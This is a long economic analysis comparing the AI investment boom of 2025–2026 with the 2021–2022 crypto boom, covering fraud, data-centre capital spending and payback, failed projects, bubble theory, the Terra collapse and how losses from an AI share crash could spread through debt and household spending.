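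One case suggests that these conditions matter more than the technology. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, promised the public high returns from automated trading software and accepted only Bitcoin. It collected Bitcoin worth about $1.7 billion, some of it from at least 23,000 Americans, and an American court ruled against its founder in 2023. The American futures regulator later used the case to warn people about trading programs that supposedly run on AI. Although the company advertised software, it took its money through crypto, and the result looked like a crypto fraud. It took in more than three times as much as Nate, Joonko and Builder.ai raised together.

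Professional investors backed FTX, so they are a weaker safeguard against fraud than they sound. The table shows what the known fraud cases cost per dollar invested. The AI total is private investment in 2025, as reported in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, and the crypto start-up total comes from Sloan.

| Cases | Money involved | Compared with | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO scams, as Satis counted them | $1.34 billion | $11.9 billion raised in ICOs | 11 |
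| The same without AriseBank's false claim | $0.74 billion | $11.3 billion | 7 |
| FTX's shareholders | $1.7 billion | About $50 billion invested in crypto start-ups, 2021–22 | 3.4 |
| Nate, Joonko and Builder.ai | About $0.5 billion | $285.9 billion invested in AI companies, 2025 | 0.2 |

On these numbers, fraud took a far smaller share of the money in AI than in crypto, but the evidence is stronger for some rows than others. Satis relied on online opinion, while a court settled the FTX figure. The AI row includes two sets of unproven charges and a company that has not been convicted of anything. It also compares money raised over several years with one year of investment, which makes the share look too high. The table can't include the scams that the FBI and Chainalysis count, because nobody knows how much the victims had invested in total, or whether they were investing.

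Timing is the biggest weakness in the comparison. FTX looked sound until a year after the peak, so a table like this one made at the end of 2021 would have shown little fraud among crypto start-ups. The AI sell-off may be too recent to have exposed the worst cases. Hidden frauds would have to cost investors nearly $10 billion to bring AI up to FTX's 3.4 cents. That is less than 4% of a single year's private investment, and one large company with invented revenue could cause a loss of that size.

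## Misplaced investment and what it leaves behind

Honest overinvestment can waste more than fraud does, because it uses up concrete, electricity and years of skilled work. The AI build-out has used far more of these than blockchain did, so wasting even a modest share of them would be a larger loss to society than the whole crypto boom. AI investment is also likely to leave more behind.

### How a high price misdirects money

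Suppose a share trades at $100, and the company earns $6 a share every year and pays it all out. Those future profits are worth $60 a share to an investor who wants a 10% return, and an investor who pays $100 gets only 6%. If the company sells new shares at $100, it raises money at 6% when investors would normally want 10% for that risk.

A project that earns 7% now looks worth building. The company raises $100 million, builds it, and earns $7 million a year, which leaves the existing shareholders better off. But the same builders and engineers could have produced $10 million a year elsewhere. Even without any lying, society loses $3 million a year, worth $30 million today if the project lasts forever.

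Managers could invest the cheap money where it earns 10%, but people who paid a high price for an AI company expect it to spend on AI. Christopher Polk and Paola Sapienza found in 2009 that American companies with overpriced shares tended to invest more, and that the shares of companies that invested heavily did poorly afterwards. Cloud companies also keep building for fear that if they stop while their rivals continue, they may lose customers for good. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* warns that such defensive spending could crowd out other investment.

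Token sales can make raising money even cheaper for companies, because most tokens give buyers no share of profits. The software company Block.one raised about $4 billion by selling EOS tokens in 2017 and 2018. It then held much of the money in American government bonds, so the sale was largely a transfer from buyers to the company.

When a boom's money does pay for people and equipment, it can raise costs for other buyers. Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics-card market, estimated that miners and speculators bought a quarter of the cards sold in early 2021, while gamers paid far above list price. More recently, memory makers have moved production towards AI chips, and memory for ordinary computers and phones has become much more expensive. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, warned in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*,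 that technology companies' debts could also raise the cost of capital for other businesses.

### What each boom spent

Estimates of venture funding for crypto start-ups in 2021 and 2022 range from about $50 billion to just over $60 billion. Bitpro, a consultancy, estimated in 2022 that Ethereum miners had spent about $15 billion on graphics cards in two years.

Spending on Bitcoin machines is harder to estimate, but miners' income gives a rough idea. At 900 new coins a day and average prices of about $47,000 in 2021 and $28,000 in 2022, miners earned around $25 billion over the two years. They probably spent about $9 billion of that on electricity, at five cents a kilowatt-hour. If they spent two-thirds of the rest on machines, that adds about $10 billion, bringing total spending in the blockchain boom to $80 billion, give or take $15 billion.

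Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

| Year | Capital spending by the four companies |
|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion |
| 2025 | About $410 billion |
| 2026 (their forecasts) | $720–740 billion |

Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter went to its cloud business. But the four companies spent only about $150 billion in 2023, before most of the AI building began. Even if they would have spent that much each year without AI, the extra spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about $850 billion, more than ten times the blockchain total. The table also leaves out other builders. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds as much as $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns Elon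 Musk's AI company xAI, for a 2026 total of $828 billion.

The companies' spending has grown faster than their income. Fitzgerald found that their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026 from $209 billion a year earlier. They are borrowing to cover some of the gap.

### The payback test

In June 2026 the Nasdaq slipped nearly 3% in a week as investors wondered whether all this spending would ever earn enough, according to CBS News' *Big Tech is all in on AI*. A simple formula puts a number on "enough":

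Required yearly revenue ≈ K(r + 1/n) / m

If investors spend $740 billion on equipment that stays useful for five years, they have to recover a fifth of the price each year, which is $148 billion. If they also want a yearly return of 10% of the full price, they need another $74 billion, for a total of $222 billion a year. When running costs such as electricity and staff take half of revenue, that requires $444 billion in yearly revenue.

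The answer depends heavily on n and m. The table keeps K and r the same.

| Useful life | Margin 30% | Margin 50% | Margin 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,069 billion | $641 billion | $458 billion |
| 5 years | $740 billion | $444 billion | $317 billion |
| 6 years | $658 billion | $395 billion | $282 billion |
| 10 years | $493 billion | $296 billion | $211 billion |

Alphabet said that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to 40. If the data centres last 20 years on average, the mix is equivalent to a single asset that lasts about eight years, so n is about eight. Using that figure for all four companies lowers the required revenue to about $334 billion. The six-year life is an accounting assumption, though, and a chip can become uneconomic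 sooner if newer ones do the same work with much less electricity.

The formula slightly overstates the amount required each year, because it charges the full 10% on the original price even after the owners have recovered part of it. Equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, would lower the figure from $444 billion to about $390 billion. But the formula also leaves out spending, because it covers only one year's building. The four companies spent about $1.4 trillion from 2024 to 2026, which requires $840 billion a year on the same assumptions.

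The two largest model developers are well short of these figures. Anthropic's annual revenue run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), and OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). Together that is $131 billion, or 30% of $444 billion. A run rate projects revenue from a recent period over a whole year. Anthropic's actual third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which would make $68 billion over a year.

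To reach $444 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue would have to grow 3.4-fold. They have achieved similar growth before. In *An update on AI's most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) calculated that the companies' combined run rate more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. But OpenAI's run rate has hardly changed since the end of September, so their combined growth since then has depended on Anthropic.

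AI also earns money outside these two companies, for example by improving Meta's advertising, so their revenue understates the total. The cloud companies' revenue is a second check, since they own most of the buildings. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter and Google's grew by 103% (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*). Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, up 48%, while Microsoft's capital spending was $45.2 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). Together, the three took in about $39 billion more a quarter than a year earlier, or $158 billion more a year.

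The three companies other than Meta spent roughly $338 billion in 2025. The formula requires that spending to bring in $203 billion a year with a five-year life, or $153 billion with Alphabet's mix. If all the growth in cloud revenue counts as a return on the 2025 spending, it roughly meets the lower requirement and falls about a quarter short of the higher one. The same companies could spend up to $595 billion in 2026, which would require between $269 billion and $357 billion a year. To meet that requirement, cloud revenue would have to grow by about twice as many dollars in the coming year as it did in the last one.

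Some of that cloud revenue is money from AI developers' investors. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and its suppliers count those payments as sales. Adding developers' revenue to cloud companies' revenue would therefore count many dollars twice. Anthropic's customers nearly covered its costs, leaving an operating loss of only $567 million. OpenAI's operating loss was $13.5 billion, more than its revenue for the quarter, so it spent over two dollars for every dollar customers paid.

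Anthropic's share price already assumes very high growth. The research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its earlier valuation of $965 billion. It went public in November at about $1.5 trillion. Investors were therefore expecting one developer to earn about as much revenue as the formula requires from all the 2026 construction.

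### Projects that failed

Most serious corporate blockchain projects were honest, but many still failed. In December 2017 the Australian stock exchange, ASX, decided to replace its system for recording share ownership with one built on a form of blockchain. It repeatedly delayed the launch. In November 2022, after a review by the consultancy Accenture found serious problems with the design, ASX stopped work and wrote off about A$250 million. It later chose a conventional system. Brokers and software suppliers had also spent years preparing for the blockchain system, and ASX set aside A$70 million to compensate and support them.

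The design problems may explain why ASX's project failed, but blockchain was a poor choice from the start. A blockchain is useful when people don't trust anyone to keep a record, but ASX's users already trusted the exchange to keep theirs, so it took on extra complexity for a benefit it largely didn't need.

TradeLens had a better reason to exist. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had found that sending refrigerated goods from East Africa to Europe could involve nearly 30 people and organisations and more than 200 exchanges of information. In 2018 Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a platform that let shipping lines, ports and customs officers share shipping documents. Several of Maersk's largest competitors joined, and the platform came to cover about half of the world's container cargo. But in November 2022 Maersk and IBM announced that they would close it, saying that the industry had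 not cooperated enough to make it commercially viable.

Maersk's rivals were uncomfortable with a platform it had helped to create, even though blockchain could prove that nobody had altered a document. The underlying idea survived, and in 2023 nine large shipping lines, including Maersk, committed to replacing paper bills of lading, the documents that give title to a cargo, with electronic ones by 2030.

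The best-known figure for AI failures is that 95% of company pilots showed no return. *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based it on a review of about 300 public projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses collected at conferences. The figure helped unsettle technology shares that August.

Critics noticed that the 95% consists mostly of organisations that never ran a pilot. For AI tools built for a specific task, 60% of the organisations had considered one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General chatbots did much better, with 50% of organisations trying them and 40% deploying them. The group also judged success partly from what people told it, measured it over a short period after each pilot, and was developing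 AI agent technology of the sort it recommended as the remedy.

Larger surveys in 2026 still found small gains. Economists including Nicholas Bloom of Stanford University reported in February that about 70% of nearly 6,000 companies in four countries used AI, but more than 80% had seen no effect on productivity or employment over three years. The companies expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. In a PwC survey of more than 4,400 chief executives, 56% said AI had neither raised revenue nor cut costs, while 12% said it had done both. These surveys have far better samples than the MIT group's, but they rely on managers' impressions and mostly describe 2025 and earlier.

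Anthropic's annualized revenue rose ninefold, from $9 billion to $81 billion, in the first ten months of 2026. PitchBook estimated that companies accounted for 80% of Anthropic's business and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. A company may pay for one disappointing pilot, but it is unlikely to then buy much more of the same product. The gains seem to go to a minority of heavy users, which would fit both the surveys and the sales. PwC's 2026 study of AI performance, cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, also found returns concentrated among companies with strong complementary skills.

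### The defence of bubbles

Some economists think society needs bubbles, or at least benefits from them. The economic historian Carlota Perez made the broadest version of this case in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She described five technological revolutions since 1771, each with two phases. In the installation phase, speculators invest heavily in the new technology and build far more than current customers need. In the deployment phase, which follows a crash, ordinary businesses put the cheap infrastructure to use.

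Investors seeking a normal return would have built fewer railways and internet cables, because much of the benefit went to people who never paid for it. A bubble can correct this underinvestment, since excessive optimism makes up for the returns investors can't capture, but more optimism isn't always better. Perez also thought that prosperity after a crash depended on governments reforming finance and regulation.

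Perez fitted her scheme to five cases in hindsight, which makes it hard to test. It also doesn't clearly apply to AI. She argued in 2024 that AI belongs to the information revolution that began in the 1970s, which on her account has already been through its installation phase and the dot-com crash.

In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf studied American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones that went public were worth more on their first day of trading. Hot-market start-ups also produced more patents, and later inventors cited those patents more often.

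The researchers' explanation is the risk that a sound project runs out of money. Suppose a start-up needs two payments of $5 million and has a 25% chance of being worth $60 million. Its expected value is $15 million and its cost is $10 million. If there is a 50% chance that nobody will make the second payment, whatever the project's merits, the expected value and expected cost both fall to $7.5 million, so the first investor has no reason to begin. In a hot market the second payment is much more certain, so investors can fund stranger ideas.

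The evidence covers start-ups, which need millions of dollars and test many different ideas, so it is less relevant to four giant companies building similar data centres. The finding may fit the AI laboratories better, because their early investors backed an expensive and unproven idea. Crypto start-ups also raised money in a very hot market, but it is hard to name one from 2021 that matches the successes in the older sample.

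Valentin Haddad, Paul Ho and Erik Loualiche studied American patents from 1926 to 2010 in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation* (2022). During bubbles, the stock market valued a company's patents more highly and reacted less to the harm that rivals' inventions would do to the company. Measures based on real outcomes showed no such change. A patent from a bubble was apparently about as useful as any other, but investors overpaid for it. In the paper's model, investors disagree about which company will win, and each buys a favourite with little thought for its competitors.

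The two studies support a limited defence of bubbles. Hot markets fund more experiments, some of them very good, and the inventions don't seem to be worse than usual. But neither study measures the total cost of the failures, so they can't show that a bubble was worth having.

### What is left afterwards

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (late 2023), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow divided bubbles into those that leave something useful behind and those that don't. The dot-com bust left cheap servers and offices, and a generation of young people whom start-ups had taught to program. WorldCom was a huge fraud, but other companies later used its fibre-optic cables. In his view, crypto left a few programmers who knew the secure language Rust and a lot of bad digital art.

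Doctorow doubted that large AI models would survive a bust, because they cost so much to run. He argued that customers would pay little for low-stakes uses such as games, and that high-stakes uses such as reading X-rays would need so much human checking that they saved no money. He couldn't think of a use that was both low-stakes and lucrative. Programming has come close, because a company can test code before relying on it, and programmers' time is expensive. Demand has grown far more than his argument implied, although OpenAI's losses show that his doubt about running costs was reasonable.

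The two booms leave different things behind.

| | Blockchain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Bitcoin machines, which do nothing else; graphics cards, which do | Chips, for perhaps three to six years |
| Sites | Mining sites with power connections | Data centres, substations and power lines, for decades |
| Software | Ledgers, stablecoins, faster cryptographic proofs | Open models and the tools for training them |
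| Skills | Cryptography and secure programming | Training models and handling large amounts of data |

AI's physical assets will age much faster than fibre did. Cables can last 25 years or more, and engineers can increase their capacity by changing the equipment at the ends. After five years, a cable with a 25-year life has 80% of that life left. Alphabet's mix of servers and buildings would keep about 37% of its original value after five years, nearly three-quarters of that in the buildings. If all four companies' 2026 spending followed that mix, about $259 billion would go into long-lived sites and $481 billion into equipment that would be mostly worn out or outdated by 2032.

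The owner of an overbuilt data centre has to find customers quickly. A telecoms company could leave fibre unused for ten years and still sell it, but idle chips lose much of their value in that time. The buildings and power lines stay useful for longer, and electricity suppliers may sell the power to other customers, though only where people or factories want it.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make it work, anyone can keep a copy for almost nothing, even if the developer goes bankrupt. Doctorow expected only small models to survive in this way, but DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since published very large ones. These models need expensive computers to run, but a bust would provide cheap second-hand chips. The models would gradually go out of date if nobody could afford to train new ones.

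Doctorow's verdict on blockchain is too harsh, and stablecoins are the strongest counterexample. People in countries with high inflation use them to hold dollars without an American bank account, and companies use them to pay suppliers abroad at any hour. By late 2025, more than $300 billion of them were in circulation, and the United States had passed a law requiring issuers to back them with safe assets.

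Most stablecoin transfers still serve trading. The consultancy McKinsey and the data company Artemis estimated in early 2026 that real payments made up about $390 billion of the more than $35 trillion transferred each year. If those payments saved users 2%, a figure chosen only to illustrate the scale, the gain would be about $8 billion a year. That would be a respectable annual return of 10% on the roughly $80 billion invested in blockchain in 2021 and 2022, before counting the cost of running the system. Crediting the whole gain to the boom would be generous, because the first stablecoins appeared in 2014, but the boom paid for much of the software and brought in most of the users.

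Crypto projects also funded progress on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the information behind it. For example, someone could prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s, and blockchain companies had a commercial reason to make them fast. Supporters would also count the Bitcoin network as a benefit, since it has run for almost 18 years and lets people send payments that no government can easily block. The value of that depends on who needs it, and a market price doesn't measure it.

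Cryptocurrency mining left behind sites that can house AI hardware, which Doctorow could hardly have foreseen in 2023. CoreWeave, now one of the largest companies renting out AI chips, began in 2017 by mining Ethereum with graphics cards. Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that went bankrupt in December 2022, signed 12-year contracts in 2024 to host CoreWeave's equipment. Other miners have made similar deals with Microsoft and Amazon. The miners already had large power connections, which developers often wait years to get.

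AI companies can reuse less of what Bitcoin miners built than it seems. Bitcoin mining machines are useless for AI, and an AI data centre needs far better cooling and backup power, so it costs several times as much per megawatt as a mining shed. The miners mainly passed on their place in the queue for electricity, which another company could have taken if they had never applied. That place is valuable because AI companies want power so badly, and it would lose much of its value if the AI build-out stopped.

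## Who bears the losses when prices fall

In 2022 cryptocurrencies lost about $1.8 trillion of market value, but most people who owned none were no worse off. AI shares are worth far more, many people own them through a pension, and some of the companies building data centres have borrowed heavily. A long fall in AI shares would therefore hurt people who never chose to invest in AI.

### How a price fall spreads

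The asset's owner takes the first loss, and if they bought it with their own money, the losses may stop there. If a buyer instead puts $10,000 of savings and $10,000 of borrowed money into a token, a 40% fall leaves tokens worth $12,000. After repaying the loan, the buyer has $2,000 left, a loss of 80%. After a 60% fall the tokens are worth $8,000, so the buyer loses the full $10,000 of savings and the lender loses $2,000.

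Lenders who hold crypto tokens as collateral try to avoid losses by selling the tokens while they still cover the loan. Those sales push the price down, which leads lenders to sell other borrowers' tokens too. Over about a day on 10 and 11 October 2025, crypto exchanges closed out more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money.

Some stock-market funds also have to sell when prices fall. A fund that promises twice the daily return on chip shares holds $200 of shares for every $100 its investors put in. If the shares fall 10%, it has $180 of shares and its investors have $80, so it must sell $20 of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) put American funds of this type at about $200 billion, mostly held by retail investors. That is small next to the $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. Hedge funds' borrowing from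 their brokers to buy shares had also grown by about 40% in a year.

The losses then spread more slowly through the rest of the economy. Lenders who have lost money lend less, households that feel poorer spend less, and companies with fewer customers cut jobs. After the internet bust, American unemployment did not peak until June 2003, more than three years after the Nasdaq did. The work those unemployed people would have done is a loss to society as a whole, rather than a transfer from one person to another.

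### The run on Terra

The failure of the stablecoin TerraUSD (UST) in May 2022 set off that year's chain of bankruptcies. UST relied on a second token, LUNA. A program let anyone swap one UST for $1 worth of newly created LUNA, or the reverse. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for $1 of LUNA and make two cents. The program destroyed the UST it received, and the shrinking supply was supposed to lift the price back to a dollar.

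Swapping UST for new LUNA supports UST's price only while LUNA is valuable. Swapping 1 billion UST when LUNA costs $50 creates 20 million LUNA. At $1, the same swap creates 1 billion, more than the entire supply before the crash. Anyone who expects so many new tokens will sell LUNA first, which lowers its price and makes the next swap create even more.

*Anatomy of a Run*, by Liu, Makarov and Schoar, uses Terra's public transaction records to reconstruct the collapse. It finds that people held UST mainly for the interest. Anchor, a lending program on Terra, paid depositors 19.5% a year, while the main stablecoins earned 2–3% on rival programs. Anchor's borrowers never paid enough to cover the interest. Terraform Labs, the company behind Terra, made up the difference with UST it created from its own LUNA, and by April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day. Just before the crash, Anchor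 held about 12 billion of the 18.5 billion UST in existence.

| May 2022 | What happened | Price of UST |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Two large holders withdrew about 375 million UST from Anchor, and others followed | Briefly 97.5 cents |
| 7–9 May | Terraform and its reserve foundation spent about $2.5 billion, nearly all in bitcoin, defending the price | Close to $1 |
| Late on 9 May | LUNA's total market value fell to the value of the UST outstanding | 75 cents |
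| 11–13 May | Swaps raised the supply of LUNA from under 1 billion to 5.89 trillion | Below 20 cents by the end |

The researchers thought an attack by a single manipulator was unlikely. Large holders could watch each other's withdrawals on the blockchain, which made the run faster. Small holders could see the same records but used them less well. Addresses with more than 10 million UST in Anchor lost 26% on average, while those with less than 1,000 lost 76%. The smallest depositors were still adding money on 10 May. One person can own several addresses, so the size of an address's balance is only a rough guide to personal wealth.

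An earlier rescue may have made the losses worse. UST had lost its tie to the dollar in May 2021 and recovered, and many holders took this as proof that the design worked. The SEC later alleged that a trading firm had restored the price by buying UST under a private deal with Terraform. When UST collapsed in 2022, older addresses lost more than newer ones with similar balances and trading habits.

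The hedge fund Three Arrows Capital had been a lead investor in Terra's reserve fund. It had also borrowed more than $650 million from Voyager, a firm that took token deposits from the public. Three Arrows could not repay, and Voyager went bankrupt in July. Voyager's customers lost money on a loan they had not known about.

### Who bought while others sold

*Crypto shocks and retail losses*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2023), compared Bitcoin wallets of different sizes in the days around the Terra and FTX failures. Holdings fell in wallets with more than 1,000 bitcoins and rose in wallets with less than one. The researchers concluded that large investors had probably cashed out at the expense of small ones. That conclusion may be too strong, because an exchange's wallet holds coins for thousands of customers. If customers moved their coins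 to private wallets after FTX failed, holdings would shift from large wallets to small ones without anyone selling.

They also estimated how crypto app users had done. Nearly three-quarters had downloaded an app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000. If each user had bought $100 of Bitcoin in the month of the download and every month afterwards, the median user would have put in $900 by December 2022 and lost $431. More than four-fifths would have lost money.

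These are simulated purchases, and the result depends on the end date. Bitcoin cost about $17,000 that month. A median user who stopped buying then and kept the coins would have had about $1,320 at the price on 7 December 2026, even after the latest crash. People who held LUNA or FTX's own token saw no such recovery.

### How far the damage reached banks

Cornelli and colleagues also checked whether stock markets or credit conditions had worsened more in countries with more crypto users during the two episodes, and found a weak link at best. Job losses were also concentrated in the crypto industry. Coinbase, for example, dismissed about 1,100 people, or 18% of its staff, in June 2022.

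Within three weeks of the bulletin's publication on 20 February 2023, three American banks with crypto customers had closed. The link to crypto was clearest at Silvergate, whose crypto customers had withdrawn about $8 billion, more than two-thirds of their deposits, in the last quarter of 2022. Silvergate had to sell bonds at a loss of more than $700 million to pay them. On 8 March it announced that it would shut down, and it repaid its depositors in full.

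The link to crypto was weaker at the other two banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed on 10 March, mainly served technology start-ups and had lost money on bonds as interest rates rose. Crypto clients supplied about a fifth of the deposits at Signature Bank, which regulators closed two days later. The authorities protected all depositors at both banks and charged other banks about $16 billion to cover the cost, most of which came from Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

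Trouble also spread from banks to crypto. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, had $3.3 billion of its reserves at Silicon Valley Bank, and USDC fell below 90 cents before the government stepped in. Banks were in danger because crypto companies could withdraw their deposits within days, though banks had lent these companies little.

### AI shares in ordinary savings

About 62% of Americans own shares, according to a Gallup survey cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). Another survey found that 54% of people with incomes between $30,000 and $80,000 have investment accounts. The technology sector made up 35% of the S&P 500 in October 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). That figure excludes Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which the index puts in other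 sectors.

If technology shares halved and all other shares held steady, a saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose $17,500. The loss would hurt retired people more than young savers. A retired person has to sell some shares every year, whatever the price, while a 30-year-old who keeps contributing buys more shares for the same money and may end up better off.

Most of the dollar losses would fall on the rich, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares. Foreigners would also bear some of the losses, because they own about $18 trillion of American shares.

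### Different loans, same customers

Shareholders know they can lose everything, but many lenders to AI projects expected a safer investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had sold $296 billion of bonds in 2026 by early November, including $67 billion within a week, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 in *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). The Bank of England estimates that the big technology companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as long leases and guarantees, now exceed $4 trillion, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

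*AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) describes one such arrangement. Meta owns 20% of Hyperion, its giant data centre in Louisiana, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. The venture borrowed about $27 billion, around 90% of the project's value. It has $1.12 available for every $1 due on the debt, so an 11% fall in its income would leave it short. Meta can end its leases every four years, but if the site then sells for less than an agreed price, Meta must pay the difference.

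The lenders are therefore relying on Meta, as are the investors who lent about $12.5 billion to a similar venture in Texas. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook for Meta to negative, it did the same for the debt of both projects. An investor who owned Meta's shares and both projects' bonds was less diversified than it seemed.

CoreWeave depends even more on one customer, since Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025. Its lenders include CDPQ, a Canadian pension manager. One of its loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it, so CoreWeave will have to find new business to finish repaying it.

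Investors have started to distinguish between these borrowers. A bond's spread is the extra interest it pays over a safe benchmark, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). *AI债务抛售加剧 基础设施融资风险显著分化* (2026), from the Chinese site 中财网, reports a Reuters analysis of how spreads changed over the three months to early December. The last column shows what each change would add to the cost of new borrowing.

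| Borrower | Rise in spread, basis points | Extra yearly interest on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 | $1.5 million |
| Chipmakers | 30 | $3 million |
| Data-centre projects | 118 | $11.8 million |
| Oracle | 178 | $17.8 million |
| CoreWeave and similar companies | 557 | $55.7 million |

Bonds in the last group now yield about 17.5%. If investors require that return instead of 10%, equipment that lasts five years has to earn about 20% more each year, after running costs, to pay for itself. CoreWeave has said it will avoid expensive unsecured loans and borrow against its Nvidia chips, but that would leave its other lenders less to claim if it failed.

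### Suppliers that fund their own customers

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which uses Nvidia's chips to provide it. Nvidia has also promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker reports a pre-tax profit of $7 billion. If its shares trade at 12 times yearly profit, and investors expect a similar order every year, the deal adds $84 billion to its market value. If the developer fails, the chipmaker's shareholders lose that $84 billion, although the chipmaker spent only $3 billion on the chips.

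These deals can still make sense, because the developer uses the chips and a supplier may judge a customer's prospects better than a bank can. Anthropic's paying customers nearly covered its costs in the third quarter. But if a developer fails, the supplier loses both a customer and its investment. Lucent, a maker of telephone equipment, lent billions to telecoms start-ups in the late 1990s so that they could buy its products, and many of the start-ups went bankrupt.

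### What a crash does to spending

People spend less when their wealth falls, which economists call the wealth effect. If American households lost $10 trillion and cut their spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, demand would fall by $300 billion, about 1% of US output. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, uses 2 cents for shares and puts the fall in demand at 0.65% of output. A dollar of lost housing wealth reduces spending by at least twice as much, which is one reason he thinks an AI bust would do less damage than the 2008 crisis.

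Other estimates are higher. Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, calculated in 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households over $20 trillion and could cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark global recession* projected that such a crash would cut household net worth by 8% and spending by 1.6% of GDP.

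Both estimates imply that households cut spending by about 3.5 cents per dollar lost, so they differ mainly in the size of the crash. American households held about $51 trillion in shares and funds in mid-2025, according to Econbrowser's *What If?*. The loss in Gopinath's estimate is 39% of that. A 26% fall, which Econbrowser takes from the dot-com years, would cost households about $13 trillion, close to what The Economist's figures imply.

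Tokens lost $1.8 trillion worldwide in 2022. If Americans owned a third of them, they lost $600 billion, and at 3 cents per dollar they would have cut their spending by only about $18 billion. But the 3-cent average depends heavily on rich shareholders, who can lose a lot without changing what they buy. Darren Aiello, Scott Baker and colleagues found in 2023 that American households spent more than twice as much out of each dollar of paper gains on crypto as out of gains on shares. Borrowers may have to cut back far more. Someone who borrowed $10,000 to buy tokens that are now worthless, and repays it over two years, has $5,000 a year less to spend, or 50 cents per dollar lost.

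| Case | Households' loss | Cut per dollar | Lost demand | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $10 trillion | 3 cents | $300 billion | About 1% |
| Crypto, 2022 | $600 billion | 3 cents | $18 billion | 0.07% |
| Crypto, at twice the rate | $600 billion | 6 cents | $36 billion | 0.14% |
| Crypto, with a tenth of the loss on borrowers | $600 billion | 10.4 cents | $62 billion | 0.24% |

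Even on the harshest assumption, the fall in demand from the 2022 crypto crash was about a quarter of the fall in the AI example. These calculations leave out the effect of lenders who stop lending, and AI has many more lenders who could do so.

A bust would also reduce construction. The four largest technology companies plan to spend about $320 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, an increase equal to roughly 1% of US output. Because growth measures change, spending the same amount again in 2027 would add nothing to growth, and spending less would subtract from it. The effect on the US would be smaller than these figures suggest, because many of the chips come from Taiwan. The Economist expected lost consumer spending to matter far more than lost AI investment.

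### The sell-off so far

In October 2026, before the worst of the fall, the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, with AI investment offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil. The forecast assumed that the boom in AI demand would moderate, and an IMF official listed a correction in AI shares among the main risks (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). On 26 November, a few days after the worst week, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said trouble in one market was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also found that spillovers had been limited so far and that the British financial system had held up.

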